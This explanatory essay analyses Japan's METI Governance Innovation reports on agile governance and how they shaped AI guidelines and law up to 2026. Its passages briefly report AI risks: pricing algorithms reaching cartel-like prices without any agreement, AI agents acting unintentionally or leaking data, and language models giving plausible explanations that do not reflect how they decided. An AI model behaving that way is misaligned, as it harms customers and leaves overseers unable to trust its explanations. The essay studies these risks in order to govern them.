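# Japan's Governance Innovation reports and agile governance for Society 5.0

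## What are the Governance Innovation reports, and why did METI think existing regulation would fail?

Governance Innovation is a series of four policy reports that Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published between July 2020 and September 2025. They cover how a state can keep people safe and markets fair once software, much of it built on machine learning, runs cars, factories, loans and payments. METI's study group of scholars, lawyers and executives concluded that detailed legal rules, periodic inspections and penalties for personal fault would no longer work. It proposed "agile governance" instead, in which government, companies and citizens share goals and keep revising how to reach them.

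### Society 5.0 and cyber-physical systems

The group based its picture of the future on Society 5.0, a vision that the Japanese government adopted in 2016. It is called 5.0 because it would follow hunter-gatherer, farming, industrial and information societies. Society 5.0 is meant to be a human-centred society that joins digital and physical systems to bring growth and solve social problems, such as a lack of transport for old people in shrinking villages.

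The technical core of Society 5.0 is the cyber-physical system. METI's 2020 report, *Governance Innovation: Redesigning Law and Architecture for Society 5.0*, explains that in the information society, people typed data into computers, read the results and decided what to do with them. In a cyber-physical system, sensors and cameras collect the data, software such as AI analyses it, and the result goes straight to a machine that brakes a car or adjusts a power plant. The sensors then pick up the change and the loop starts again.

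METI's 2021 report, *Governance Innovation Ver.2*, added that such systems connect to other operators' systems, cross borders and industries, and change their role while running. Its example is a virtual currency made for buying items inside a single app. As more services accept the currency, it begins to work much like legal tender, and the safety requirements for an in-app token no longer suit it.

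### The study group and its reports

METI set up the study group in 2019. Noriyuki Yanagawa, an economist at the University of Tokyo, chaired it, with the Tokyo law professor George Shishido as vice chair. Hiroki Habuka, a deputy director at METI, led the project in 2020 and is listed as lead author in 2021. The other members came from universities, law firms, an auditing firm and companies such as NEC. Neither the 2020 nor the 2021 list shows a member affiliated with a consumer group or trade union, although the panel wanted everybody affected by a system to help govern it.

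The title comes from a June 2019 meeting of the G20's trade and digital ministers in Japan. Under the heading "Governance Innovation", the ministers promised to "strive for innovation-friendly policies" and to look for barriers they could remove. The 2020 report cites this as a sign of international demand, but it also records that Japan had proposed the concept to the G20, so the statement is weaker evidence of independent agreement than it looks.

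In 2020 the group set out why the old model of regulation would fail and outlined a replacement. In 2021 it named the replacement agile governance and described it as a repeating cycle of analysis, design, evaluation and revision. The 2022 report covered how to put the model into practice, with worked examples and incentives for each party, according to the secretariat's summary slides, METI's *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION 報告書の概要* (2022). The 2025 report is about how liability and sanctions must change for the model to work.

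The reports are not law. Shishido describes the 2020 report as a summary of an internal committee's discussion and calls parts of the text "somewhat provocative". The OECD's database entry, *Governance Innovation* (2025), lists the 2020 report as non-binding.

### Governance for, of and by innovation

The group gave the new model three aims. One, governance *for* innovation, is that law should make room for new technology. For example, Japan's Installment Sales Act used a standard formula, based on factors such as income and household size, to limit the credit a card company could extend. A 2020 amendment lets licensed companies score customers with their own data and methods, and the state checks whether late payments stay within the rate each company declared.

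Governance *of* innovation means controlling the risks that come with the technology. For example, an algorithm that screens applicants for loans or jobs may disadvantage people of a particular race or religion. Governance *by* innovation means using the technology to control risks. Operators of high-pressure gas plants normally have to shut down every year for a safety inspection, but those that install sensors or similar technology and run an approved internal risk management system may operate for up to eight years without a shutdown, with inspections while the plant runs.

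The first two aims conflict, as the group admits. Removing rules to help innovators leaves the new risks uncontrolled, while adding rules to control those risks stalls the innovators. The group claimed that the argument over more or less regulation misses a deeper problem, which is that fixed codes of conduct no longer achieve either aim.

### Four assumptions that no longer hold

More than 240 Japanese laws for particular trades or activities follow the same pattern. The state defines a type of business and lists its duties. Officials inspect the business periodically, often on site. If something goes wrong, a regulator or court examines whether anybody acted with intent or negligence, and imposes a sanction. The group calls these stages rule-making, monitoring and enforcement. It argues that Society 5.0 removes the four conditions that made them work: technology changed slowly, humans gathered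 the data, humans made the decisions, and activity stayed within national borders.

When change was slow, a legislature could prescribe the right method in advance and expect it to stay right, but with fast change the prescribed method either blocks a better one or fails to address new dangers. Legal categories also become outdated. Japanese financial law sorted firms into types such as banks and fund-transfer businesses, while payment was becoming a function that many kinds of service could include. Machine learning adds to the problem. Engineers could check conventional software against its specification because the same input gave the same output until someone rewrote the code. A learning system's parameters change with the data it receives, so a test it passes at launch may be a poor guide to its behaviour a year later.

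Periodic inspection made sense when people collected evidence by hand, but a fault that appears the day after an inspection can go unnoticed until the next one. Software also hides things that an inspector could once have seen. Volkswagen's cars, for example, contained a program that made emissions look lower during tests, and it went undetected for about six years.

Enforcement depends on finding a person to blame. Japanese civil and criminal law rest mainly on intent or negligence, and negligence requires that somebody could have foreseen the harm. The group's sharpest example is in a footnote, which draws on an article from the economics site VoxEU. Several sellers use pricing algorithms, each designed independently to maximise its own seller's profit. The algorithms adjust to one another's prices, and the price can settle above what each would have charged operating alone. Customers then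 pay as if the sellers had formed a cartel, though nobody agreed to anything and the designers did not expect it. A court would struggle to decide which designer was at fault. The group points out that even if the court picked one, the designers still would not know what precaution to take next time. The footnote relies on "at least one study", which shows that such pricing can happen but not how common it is in real markets.

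When nobody knows who will be liable, developers and users also have a reason to hide problems, which is often possible with software.

National borders further limit enforcement. An online service can reach a country's citizens from anywhere, but that country's government generally cannot exercise its powers on another state's territory without that state's consent.

To explain what regulates behaviour when law weakens, the group uses the American constitutional scholar Lawrence Lessig's account of four regulating forces. Law works through the threat of punishment, social norms through criticism, and markets through prices. Architecture, the design of software and physical surroundings, works by limiting what people can do in the first place. For example, a driver can break a speed limit and then dispute it in court, but a driver whose car has software that caps its speed cannot break the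 limit and has little occasion to object to it. Users often do not know that such a restriction exists.

The group assigns law to the state, architecture mainly to businesses, and markets and norms mainly to individuals and communities. As more of life runs through software, architecture becomes more powerful. The other three forces influence the companies that control it only indirectly, through fear of a fine, a falling share price or a scandal. Network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it, further weaken the market's influence because customers cannot easily leave. The group therefore concludes that the companies that design the architecture must take part in governing it. Shishido insists in his preface that the group is not calling for architecture to control people.

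### How much of this is new with AI?

The four-part argument makes the problem seem newer than it is. Yanagawa concedes in his preface to the 2020 report that companies have long known more than their regulators, and that bank regulation already takes this into account. He means the international rules associated with the Bank for International Settlements, under which large banks have used their own risk models to help work out how much capital they must hold. He adds that economists have a developed theory of how to regulate a firm that knows more than its regulator. In his view, digitalisation makes that theory apply to more industries. That is a more modest and more believable claim than the collapse of a whole model of government.

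The speed of change is not peculiar to AI either. Yanagawa allows that digitalisation in the narrow sense may not always be the cause, and he partly blames a Japanese habit of trying to make laws without a single mistake. That habit can change without a new theory of governance. The 2021 report also cites a Thomson Reuters count of 56,624 changes to laws and regulations worldwide in 2019, or 217 per business day, which shows that rules can change, though not that these changes were the right ones.

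The premise about data partly undermines the conclusion that existing regulation would fail. A regulator with access to a constant stream of sensor data can see more than an inspector with a hammer could, as happened at the gas plants. Monitoring fails when software is closed, and Volkswagen used closed software to evade it without any AI. The problem with borders is at least as old as the internet.

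That leaves the premise that humans make the decisions, and here AI does bring something new. The group explains the difference with a forecast of drink sales in a shop. A simple model might be

y = ax₁ + bx₂ + cx₃ + dx₄

where y is sales and the four x's stand for weather, temperature, humidity and day of the week. Anyone can read from the coefficients a, b, c and d why the model expects a good day. Deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, passes the data through many layers of functions with vast numbers of parameters, and no single coefficient explains the answer. If such a system causes an accident, investigators may be unable to tell whether the algorithm or the data was to blame. A law that asks who was negligent then has trouble getting started.

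The group wanted to hand more of governance to companies because they know more than the state does. But Yanagawa also writes that with machine learning "no one has sufficient ability to make predictions", and that includes the company. This makes bank regulation a weaker precedent, since it relies on firms understanding their risks better than the state does. Companies still hold the records and can alter the system, so they are well placed to find out what went wrong. The group noted that incentives set in advance work only if businesses know enough about their own systems, so it wanted further incentives for companies to help investigators after an accident.

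### One expected future

The group condensed its view of what was coming into a table in the 2021 report, which runs as follows in slightly shortened form.

| | Society 4.0 and earlier | Society 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital technology in daily life | Separate from physical space | Merged with it and indispensable |
| What people must trust | People and things | Data and algorithms |
| Available data | Limited | Larger and more varied |
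| Who decides | Only humans | Humans, AI and other systems |
| State of systems | Stable | Fluid |
| Prediction and control | Relatively feasible | Infeasible in more areas |
| Who is responsible | Easy to identify | Hard to identify |
| Power | Tends to concentrate | Tends to concentrate more |
| Geography | Local or global | Local and global |

The table describes a single expected future, without dates or probabilities. The group offers no alternative, such as a Japan in which automation stalls or people refuse it. The economic forecasts elsewhere in the text are also single figures taken from other bodies, including one that AI and connected devices would add 132 trillion yen to Japan's real GDP in 2030. Society 5.0 is both a government goal and a prediction, and the group switches between the two with little indication. It had reason for caution, since it also reports that Japan ranked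 27th of 63 economies for digital competitiveness in 2020 and that the country's reforms up to then amounted only to Society 4.0.

The contrasts are also too sharp. In the table, "only humans" made decisions in Society 4.0, but a column in the same report dates commercial machine learning to 1990 or earlier and describes how web search, recommendations and online advertising came to depend on it. The report also acknowledges in a footnote that many of the problems attributed to crossing borders and industries began with the internet. The differences are mostly of degree, but the group uses them to argue for replacing the old institutions rather than just amending them.

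Some of the group's picture of AI still holds up well in late 2026. The group defined AI as systems that use deep learning, and saw the difficulty of predicting and explaining them as the central problem. Both choices still fit. In a column, a member from NTT Communications expected AI to design, write and test software, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

The large omission is general-purpose AI. Neither that term nor "generative AI" appears in the 2021 report, or in the chapters of the 2020 report that describe the future and diagnose the problems with the old regulatory model. The AI they describe performs specific tasks, such as driving a car, reading a medical scan or scoring a borrower. The group wrote in 2021 that deep learning systems typically have between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions of parameters. OpenAI's text-generating model GPT-3,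 released the year before, had 175 billion. The most capable models of 2026 can answer questions, write programs and carry out long tasks on a computer without needing a network of sensors.

As a remedy, the group wanted laws to regulate functions, such as payment or identification, instead of whole industries. This is sensible for a braking system or a credit score, but a general-purpose model has no single function until somebody puts it to use. A regulator who starts from the function will therefore reach the company that deployed the model well before the company that built it.

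## How is agile governance supposed to work?

The study group took the word "agile" from software development, where teams build and test a program in short rounds because they expect the requirements to change. Similarly, it wanted the company, ministry or community responsible for a system to keep checking how the system performs and to revise its methods and sometimes its aims.

### The cycle and its two loops

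In METI's 2021 report, the cycle starts with an analysis of conditions and risks. The responsible body studies whatever could affect its system, including the market, the law and other people's systems. It then sets goals by deciding what benefits it wants to bring about and how much risk it will accept. For an online marketplace, the report's sample goals include good matches between buyers and sellers, fair competition among sellers, privacy and quick settlement of disputes. The body also has to balance such goals, because they can conflict. For example, more transparency about a system that handles personal data can put privacy at risk.

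The third step is to design the system, which includes staff and rules as well as software. To protect privacy, the marketplace would build safeguards into its software from the planning stage and appoint a chief privacy officer. The group asks every designer to be open, give users real choices, involve the people affected, make the system accessible to people unused to digital technology, divide responsibility suitably, and provide a way to obtain redress.

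The body then runs the system, monitors it with real-time data where it can, and discloses its goals, design, risks and results. The group wants explanations that ordinary users can follow, such as videos or simulations, instead of long terms of service or fragments of source code. The last step is evaluation, which leads into one of two loops.

In the inner loop, the body checks whether the system met its goals and, if it did not, redesigns the system while keeping the goals. The group acknowledges that this is close to plan-do-check-act, a standard routine for improving business processes. In the outer loop, the body returns to the analysis of conditions and checks whether the goals still make sense, since new conditions may require new ones. The group says plan-do-check-act lacks this repeated review of goals and the duty to explain oneself to outsiders. It sets no timetable, noting only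 that software teams usually work in rounds of a week to a month and that governance will generally take longer.

When a body misses a target, it must decide whether the system failed or the conditions changed, which can be difficult. Yuichi Murakami (2024), in *「アジャイル・ガバナンス」の新規性*, a study of how new agile governance is, gives an example from the prefecture of Hokkaido. The prefecture's 2022 review of its regional development work showed a net loss of 3,600 residents to other regions, against a target limit of 3,000, and 36,316 foreign residents, against a target of 41,000. Officials still rated the work "broadly on track". The pandemic had disrupted migration, so it was hard to tell what the prefecture's own work had achieved. Murakami recommends separating the figures that measure success from those that only track conditions. Otherwise, a body can blame any failure on the conditions and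 then change the goal.

### Many parties and several layers

METI's 2022 report, *Agile Governance Update*, describes the model as having three elements: many stakeholders, an agile method and a layered structure. The agile method is the cycle just described.

Companies have the central role because they design the systems and hold most of the data. The group wants them to help write rules instead of only following them, and to monitor and explain their own conduct. It has mainly large, listed companies in mind and would ask less of small firms, depending on their size and risks.

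Government would no longer write, monitor and enforce all the rules alone. It would bring the parties together, offer incentives, certify companies and help build shared digital infrastructure. It would also test its own rules. Japan's regulatory sandbox, for example, lets companies try new technology under limited conditions, and officials can use the results to revise the law. The scheme began in August 2018 and had 13 certified projects by the end of November 2019.

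Citizens would judge services, express their values and take part in design. In October 2020 the city of Kakogawa became the first in Japan to adopt Decidim, an online tool that Barcelona and Helsinki also use to gather residents' views and connect them to policy. The group admits that ordinary people otherwise have little influence. They can vote, comment on draft policies or stop buying a product, but those comments have had too little effect on what officials do.

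The layers matter because one service often depends on several others. A travel app that combines trains, buses and taxis has to identify passengers, match them with vehicles and take payment. If every operator had to examine all the others' systems, the app would be impractical. The group therefore wants shared, trusted systems for common functions such as identification and payment. Each operator would be responsible for its own part, and every layer would run its own cycle.

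### From a legal goal to a working method

Goal-based regulation lets companies run the inner loop because the law specifies the required result and leaves the method to them. The legal goal is a minimum that every system must reach, and companies can set further goals for their own services.

In 2020 the group set out the drawbacks of a law that states only a goal. Officials gain discretion, companies cannot easily tell what the law forbids, and firms without specialists struggle to show that they comply. Some companies will then do too much and others too little. The group proposes non-binding standards and guidelines, written by companies together with users, engineers, lawyers and auditors. A standard can even be software that a small firm plugs into its own system to collect the data it needs for compliance. Japan was already moving this way with electrical appliances, replacing detailed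 requirements for dimensions and materials with requirements for safe performance and accepting industrial standards as a guide to meeting them.

Murakami describes a fuller version in shipping. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, sets the goals, the functions a ship must perform and the procedure for checking that detailed rules fit them. Private bodies such as classification societies, which inspect and certify ships, write the detailed rules. The more a rule depends on changing technology, the lower it sits in the hierarchy and the more private bodies control it, while public authorities keep control of the overall framework. Murakami adds that no general theory shows how to divide rules between public and private bodies, so regulators have to decide field by field.

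Standards also go out of date, and the group warns that they can block innovation if regulators treat them as binding. A company must therefore be free to reach the goal in another way, but it has to show publicly how it does so, which the group calls "comply and explain".

"Comply and explain" is a deliberate change from "comply or explain", the principle behind Japan's Corporate Governance Code, under which listed companies either follow a recommendation or explain why they don't. In a 2018 METI survey, half of the companies that answered said they would rather comply as far as possible than explain, and 28% said they complied only formally, with some measures not yet in real use. "Comply and explain" requires companies to explain even when they comply. But a company that complies only formally can also give an explanation that doesn't reflect what it does, and the group lets companies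 withhold trade secrets and sensitive details about their core business. The explanation is useful only if somebody outside the company can check it. The group lists ways to do this, from peer review to outside audits and certification, and leaves the choice to the parties.

### Consumer credit and gas plants

Japan's reform of consumer credit shows how the two loops might work. The standard lending formula became outdated once lenders could, with a customer's consent, collect purchase histories and use algorithms to estimate whether the person would repay. The 2020 amendment kept the aim of limiting lending to what people can repay, but it let a company use its own scoring system once METI had certified it. The system is then judged by the late-payment rate the company declared.

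Suppose a company declares a rate of 3% and the true figure reaches 5%. The inner loop handles this case. The company might find that its model overrates people with irregular incomes, and it would correct the model or lower their limits while keeping the 3% target. METI can see that something is wrong even if nobody there understands the model.

Now suppose that late payments stay at 2%, but many customers are paying their card bills with loans from elsewhere. The system still works by the declared measure, and only the outer loop can reveal the problem, because the fault is in the goal. The late-payment rate measures the lender's risk well but the customer's hardship poorly. Somebody has to propose a better measure, and a company that is doing well on the current one has little reason to propose one.

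A simpler case is the 2017 reform that lets some high-pressure gas plants run for up to eight years without a shutdown. It kept the goal of plant safety and changed only the method of checking it.

In both cases, the state kept its goal and accepted a new method of meeting it. Both examples support the argument for goal-based regulation, but neither is evidence that the outer loop works. The gas reform also came three years before the group's first report, so Japan could already make this kind of legal change without a new theory of governance.

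### Governance of governance

Somebody also has to decide which risks to leave to law, companies, markets, shared infrastructure or citizens. The group calls this "governance of governance". In its sample arrangement, the law sets the goal, companies choose the method, and customers and communities keep judging the results. If the parties need to cooperate, the government or a neutral body brings them together to build infrastructure. The overall design goes through the same cycle as the rest of the system.

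The group wants different arrangements for different technologies. It would often leave low-risk products to the market without any special law. Where customers cannot judge whether a company has met its goals, a neutral institution could certify the company. The group accepts that the law may need detailed rules for systems such as nuclear power plants, where an accident could be extremely serious.

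The nuclear exception is sensible, but it weakens the general argument. The group argued against detailed rules because technology changes quickly and companies know more than regulators. Nuclear operators also know much that regulators do not. Nuclear power differs in the size of the possible disaster, so the group is accepting that a large enough danger can outweigh the drawbacks of fixed rules. The group does not say how large the danger must be, so a regulator facing a new and poorly understood technology cannot tell from the model whether to treat it like a shopping app or a reactor. Nuclear power is also a warning about co-regulation. Murakami notes that critics blamed cosy relations between government and industry for making it ineffective in that field.

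Who would make these decisions is also unsettled. In 2021 the group called for specialised public agencies open to experts and stakeholders, and pointed to the Digital Architecture Design Center, which Japan had set up in May 2020 for this purpose. In 2022 it wrote that businesses, together with the individuals and communities involved in proposing a technology, should take the lead because they know most about it. It said they should do this without being bound by their own interests, which is a lot to ask of a company helping to decide whether a law should apply to its own product.

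### Can the powerful move the goalposts?

If the people who run a system can revise its goals, they can make a failure count as a success by changing how they measure it. The group's own account of online platforms gives reason to take this worry seriously. In 2021 the group wrote that very large platforms increasingly dictate the terms on which people and businesses use them, and have little incentive to change unless they face legal sanctions or fatal damage to their reputation. It concluded that the agile cycle may not be working satisfactorily in markets.

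A company can revise its own targets, but it cannot go below the minimum that the law requires. This protects people well when the legal requirement is measurable, but much less when the law requires "fairness" or "appropriate" care, because the company then has a large say in what those words mean in practice.

The group's 2022 report arranged goals in a hierarchy, with the values behind the Constitution at the top. These values develop slowly, through long public deliberation, and agile governance would not make them change rapidly. The fast cycle applies lower in the hierarchy, where people turn broad values into specific goals. For a delivery drone service, for example, the value of well-being becomes the goal of access to necessary goods wherever people live.

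This addresses the fear that a ministry or company could quickly rewrite basic rights, but not the worry about measures of success, which are set lower in the hierarchy, where the group wants change to be fast. A lender can support the principle of equality in every public statement and still choose a measure of fairness that its scoring system happens to pass. The higher values are also less fixed than the reassurance implies, because the group expected values formed by small groups of stakeholders to spread upward, changing or adding to the higher ones "more frequently than at present".

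Murakami proposes a stronger safeguard, in which legislatures and courts act as a counterweight to fast decisions. He worries that such decisions can sacrifice democracy, fairness and long-term soundness. His example is France in 2020, where the government imposed a lockdown on 17 March and parliament put emergency powers into law by 24 March, as French legal doctrine required. Japan took about six weeks to make the same move from executive measures to a statute. In May, a French law limiting travel to 100 kilometres from home came into force a day late because the Constitutional Council was still reviewing it. In the meantime, the government could only ask people to stay near home.

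The same principle applies here, although a lockdown is very different from a credit score and the French government was changing its measures more than its goals. A body could act quickly on a new goal as long as an independent institution had to confirm the goal by a set date. The group's 2022 report calls for stakeholders to be involved in updating the criteria for success. That is a weaker check, because a company can listen to its critics and then go ahead anyway.

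### How much of the model is new?

The term "agile governance" is older than the reports. Murakami traces it to a 2007 paper on managing large software projects, and the group cites a 2018 World Economic Forum (WEF) white paper that applied it to policymaking.

Murakami also finds little new in involving many stakeholders. Governments, police, customs officers and traders have long had to settle conflicts over how to apply international treaties. Co-regulation also has a history in Japan. As computers spread from the 1970s, they interfered with radios and other equipment, so the postal ministry prepared technical standards. On the day it was due to publish them, four industry associations announced that they would regulate the problem themselves, reportedly with help from METI's predecessor. Their scheme became part of a lasting division of work between ministries and industry.

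Murakami sees the timing of decisions as the new element in agile governance. Officials are expected to act before they are sure they are right and to correct their mistakes quickly, whereas Japanese administration has tended to assume that it makes none. He still describes a precedent in Hokkaido, which between 1997 and 1999 reviewed public projects that had stalled or lost their value as conditions changed, and halted some of them. That review was a special exercise for troubled projects, while agile governance would make such reviews routine.

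In *「GOVERNANCE INNOVATION Ver.2 ― アジャイル・ガバナンスのデザインと実装に向けて」を読む*, Hiroshi Nakagawa (2021) emphasised that agile governance evaluates how rules are working and can then change how people apply them, or even the goals behind them. He was writing about the version of the second report that METI released in February 2021. He judged the model more flexible and more responsive to reality than governance by rules, and connected it with actor-network theory, a school of sociology that treats people, organisations and objects as parts of one network that influence each other. Nakagawa, whose view was favourable, soon joined the project himself and was a member of the study group by January 2022.

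As Nakagawa's account suggests, the outer loop is the most distinctive part of the model, but companies already had a version of it. The group points to ISO 27001, an international information security standard under which organisations regularly reassess their risks and update their objectives. The group extended this routine to laws, markets and public infrastructure, where a change of goal affects people who never agreed to it.

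International bodies were developing similar ideas at the same time. In November 2020, Japan and six other countries, including the United Kingdom, Singapore and Canada, formed Agile Nations, a network for cooperation on rules that promote innovation. The next month, the WEF published a toolkit for regulators. Murakami lists seven tools from it: anticipating future risks, regulating by outcomes, running experiments, using self-regulation and co-regulation, using data, joining up the work of different agencies, and cooperating across borders. In October 2021, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issued a recommendation covering outcome-based rules, data-driven enforcement and international cooperation.

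These parallels show that the ideas had wide appeal, but they are not independent confirmation. A WEF council helped to establish Agile Nations, and the OECD's recommendation followed the WEF's toolkit. METI co-founded the WEF's technology centre in Japan in 2018. The centre's head, Chizuru Suga, observed the study group's work in 2020 and by 2022 was running the METI division that served as the group's secretariat.

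The main difference is that the WEF and the OECD wrote mostly for regulators, while METI's group also covered how companies govern themselves, how markets discipline them and how citizens take part. A regulator can adopt one tool from the WEF's list without the others, but METI's model needs companies, officials and citizens to change their roles together. Companies set their own methods and targets under this model, so they can be trusted only as far as others are able to check them.

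## How far did the reports shape Japan's AI policy?

METI applied the study group's ideas to AI almost at once. In July 2021, the month of the group's second report, METI's *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021) set out a separate expert panel's views on what kind of rules AI needed. Unlike the study group, this panel included representatives of consumer organisations. It adapted the group's definition of governance, defining AI governance as the design and operation of technical, organisational and social systems that keep risks at a level stakeholders accept and maximise the benefits. Japan's 2026 national guidelines define AI governance in nearly the same words.

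### Why METI preferred guidance to law

The panel took its main argument from the 2020 report, that the state should set goals and let companies decide how to meet them. Japan already had goals in its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which the government issued in 2019. But when members of an industry group tried to turn AI principles into in-house rules, they found they needed more practical guidance. The panel feared that a binding rule at the level between principles and in-house rules would harm innovation, and recommended a non-binding one.

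The panel also had practical reasons. The same company rarely supplies the data, builds the system and runs it, and a supplier cannot control everything its customers do with the product. A standard written for experienced companies could discourage beginners. Some firms feared that even a voluntary checklist would become compulsory in practice, so the panel wanted guidance on how to organise the work instead of a list of requirements.

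The panel judged binding requirements for AI across all industries "unnecessary at the moment". If Japan needed binding rules later, the panel thought they should cover particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Face recognition that unlocks a phone, for example, raises different problems from cameras that watch everyone in a city centre. The panel preferred to leave AI in cars and healthcare to the regulators who already knew those fields.

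The evidence for this judgement was weaker than the conclusion suggests. The panel relied on industry's opinions and on efforts to teach consumers about AI. Yet its summary of comments sent to the European Commission shows that many companies accepted, in principle, binding rules for high-risk AI, though none of them favoured such rules for all AI. The comments therefore supported rejecting a law that covered every AI system, but not rejecting one limited to high-risk systems.

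The panel adopted less of the group's work on enforcement. It described the group's proposals for accident investigations and for suspending charges against companies that cooperate, but left monitoring and enforcement as issues for later. It also conceded that companies might have too little reason to follow voluntary guidance. One idea was to give companies that respect AI principles extra points when they bid for government contracts.

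Agile governance soon spread beyond METI. In December 2021 the government made it one of the Digital Principles for reviewing existing laws and administration, but gave the term a narrower meaning. Regulators were to replace uniform rules set in advance with risk-based performance requirements, let private firms choose how to meet them, and keep improving policy with data. The principle did not include the study group's broader idea that citizens and markets also help to govern.

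### From a model of society to a company routine

METI released version 1.1 of its Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles in January 2022. In April 2024, METI and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) merged them with two older MIC guidelines to form the AI Guidelines for Business, which are also non-binding. The current edition is MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026).

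The ministries recommend agile governance by name and describe many parties running the cycle across companies, regulation, infrastructure, markets and social norms, but the instructions that follow are for individual companies. A company studies an AI system's benefits and risks, how society is likely to receive it, and how much experience the company has. If it decides to go ahead, it follows the remaining steps of the study group's cycle.

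The inner loop is easy to recognise because the company keeps checking and improving its management system. The outer loop is also present but weaker. MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026) puts a renewed analysis of conditions and risks as the sixth and last step, due "at an appropriate time" that the company chooses. The company also reviews its goals "as necessary". Its goals should fit its purpose and management philosophy, and it should consider the opinions of outside stakeholders, whereas the study group had wanted those stakeholders to take part in setting the goals.

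The guidelines also keep part of "comply and explain". The ministries ask companies to explain regularly how they follow the common principles, though not necessarily to disclose algorithms or source code. In the appendix, they ask companies only to consider publishing their wider governance practices. The guidelines contain almost nothing on "governance of governance", which is understandable because a company cannot decide which risks the country should leave to law.

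MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) traces each body's contribution to the merger as follows.

| Part of the guidelines | Main source |
|---|---|
| Basic philosophies and principles | The Social Principles of 2019, reworked in line with the OECD's and other foreign principles |
| Common principles and advice for developers, providers and business users | MIC's guidelines on AI research and AI use |
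| Rules of conduct for the most advanced AI | The G7's Hiroshima AI Process |
| Building AI governance | METI's Governance Guidelines of 2022 |

The part built on METI's guidelines fills less than three of the main text's forty or so pages, although an appendix expands it with practical advice and examples from ten companies and the city of Kobe. The preface also repeats the study group's case against detailed legal rules. The reports therefore gave the guidelines a justification and a procedure, but most of the guidance for companies on safety, fairness or privacy comes from other sources.

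### Updating the guidelines for AI agents

The ministries apply the cycle to the guidelines themselves. In MIC's outline of the first edition, from April 2024, they called it a "living document" that reflected agile governance. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025) lists further versions in November 2024 and March 2025, and version 1.2 followed on 31 March 2026. Three values at the top stay fixed: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. This matches the hierarchy of goals in the group's 2022 report.

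Version 1.2 added AI agents and physical AI. The ministries define an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal. Physical AI takes in information through sensors, works out how to reach a goal that humans have set, and acts without human intervention. Physical AI is very close to the cyber-physical system that the group envisioned in its 2020 report.

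The ministries' slides on the update, *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), list the new risks. Agents may do things nobody intended, send internal data to outsiders and give attackers more ways in, and their complexity can make them harder to control. The ministries advise companies to give agents only the permissions they need, build in points where a human decides, and check the record of what an agent has done. They also warn that the reasons a language model gives for a decision are only plausible ones, not a description of its internal logic. This matters for "comply and explain", because a company that passes on its model's reasons may not be explaining how the decision was made.

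According to the March 2026 minutes of METI's guideline panel, some expert members suggested adding specific safeguards to the guidelines, such as running agents in isolated environments, and setting out how to divide responsibility between agents and humans. The ministries mentioned "agentic AI", in which several agents work together, only in a footnote and planned to return to it in a later year.

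Frequent revision can also make guidelines too long, because the agile cycle does not require anyone to remove old advice when adding new advice. Small firms most need simple guidance and have the least time to read a long document. METI's minutes of the panel's November 2025 meeting record a complaint, made in the opening remarks, that the guidelines had become excessively long. The ministries responded with a short user's guide and a chatbot to help readers find the parts they need.

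### The G7 and the Hiroshima AI Process

Japan also promoted the idea abroad. In April 2023 it hosted the G7's digital ministers, whose declaration supported agile governance for emerging technologies. The other governments were willing to accept the idea, but the declaration doesn't show that they had been looking for it, since a host country has a large say in the wording.

The following month, the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and started a process to agree on international rules for generative AI. By December 2023 it had produced a policy framework with principles for everyone involved in AI and a code of conduct for developers of the most advanced systems. Under the code, developers should test systems before and after release, report incidents, protect their models from theft and help users identify AI-generated content. The tests should cover, among other things, whether a system makes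 it easier to build biological weapons or attack computer networks, and whether it can copy itself.

The code covers general-purpose models and sets out what the companies that build them should do, which the study group's early reports did not. The ministries then incorporated the code into the national guidelines.

The process resembles agile governance in some ways. The code is voluntary, its drafters expected that they would update it, and since February 2025 companies have been able to publish reports on how they follow it. By March 2026, 25 organisations had done so, nine of them Japanese companies. But the code grew out of the OECD's AI principles, and other governments were promoting voluntary commitments in 2023, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence that METI's reports shaped the code.

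### The AI Promotion Act and the Basic Plan

Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed the country's first general law on AI on 28 May 2025, after the Cabinet approved the bill on 28 February. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, most provisions took effect on 4 June and the rest by September.

The AI Promotion Act is a "basic law", a type of statute that sets out principles and government tasks. It created an AI Strategic Headquarters, led by the prime minister and including every Cabinet minister. The government must draw up guidelines in line with international norms, study cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, consider countermeasures and advise businesses. Companies have a general duty to cooperate, and the headquarters can ask them for help. The Act has no material penalties for failing to do so, according to JD Supra's legal summary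 *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation in 2025*.

The Act shares the study group's reliance on voluntary action, existing laws for each industry and continuous monitoring by the government, but it is not goal-based regulation in the group's full sense. Clifford Chance's *Japan's Inaugural AI Regulations* (2025) called the AI bill "unexpectedly short and abstract", and most of its provisions were general principles. The bill did not make "comply and explain" a legal duty, and it gave officials no figure to check comparable to the late-payment rate that lenders had to declare under the consumer credit reform.

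Documents under the Act provide the details. On 19 December 2025, the headquarters issued a guideline to encourage voluntary efforts by everyone who develops or uses AI. The AI Guidelines for Business supplement the Act by turning its policy into practical steps for companies. On 23 December, the Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan. Hamamoto, writing for the technology company TIMEWELL, reports that the plan includes generative AI tools for 100,000 public servants and more than 1 trillion yen of investment in AI.

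The plan would also expand Japan's AI Safety Institute to about 200 staff. The government set up the institute in February 2024 to study how to evaluate AI. The expansion is a useful addition to the study group's model because a larger institute would narrow the gap in knowledge between companies and the state.

By July 2026 the government's emphasis was on using AI. In that month's slides on AI policy, the Cabinet Office gave priority to industry-specific AI and physical AI. It also called for flexible responses as the technology advances and for ministries to review their own work. Both calls are at least compatible with agile governance, but any government might say the same about a fast-changing technology.

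### Did the reports cause the policy?

Oberlaender's conference paper *Japan's Developing Agile Governance* (August 2026) argues that METI's reports helped to institutionalise agile governance. In his view, they mobilised stakeholders, shaped expectations and made a gradual approach to regulation seem legitimate. He also finds that Japan adopted international ideas about trustworthy AI selectively, stressing flexibility, experiments and industrial competitiveness.

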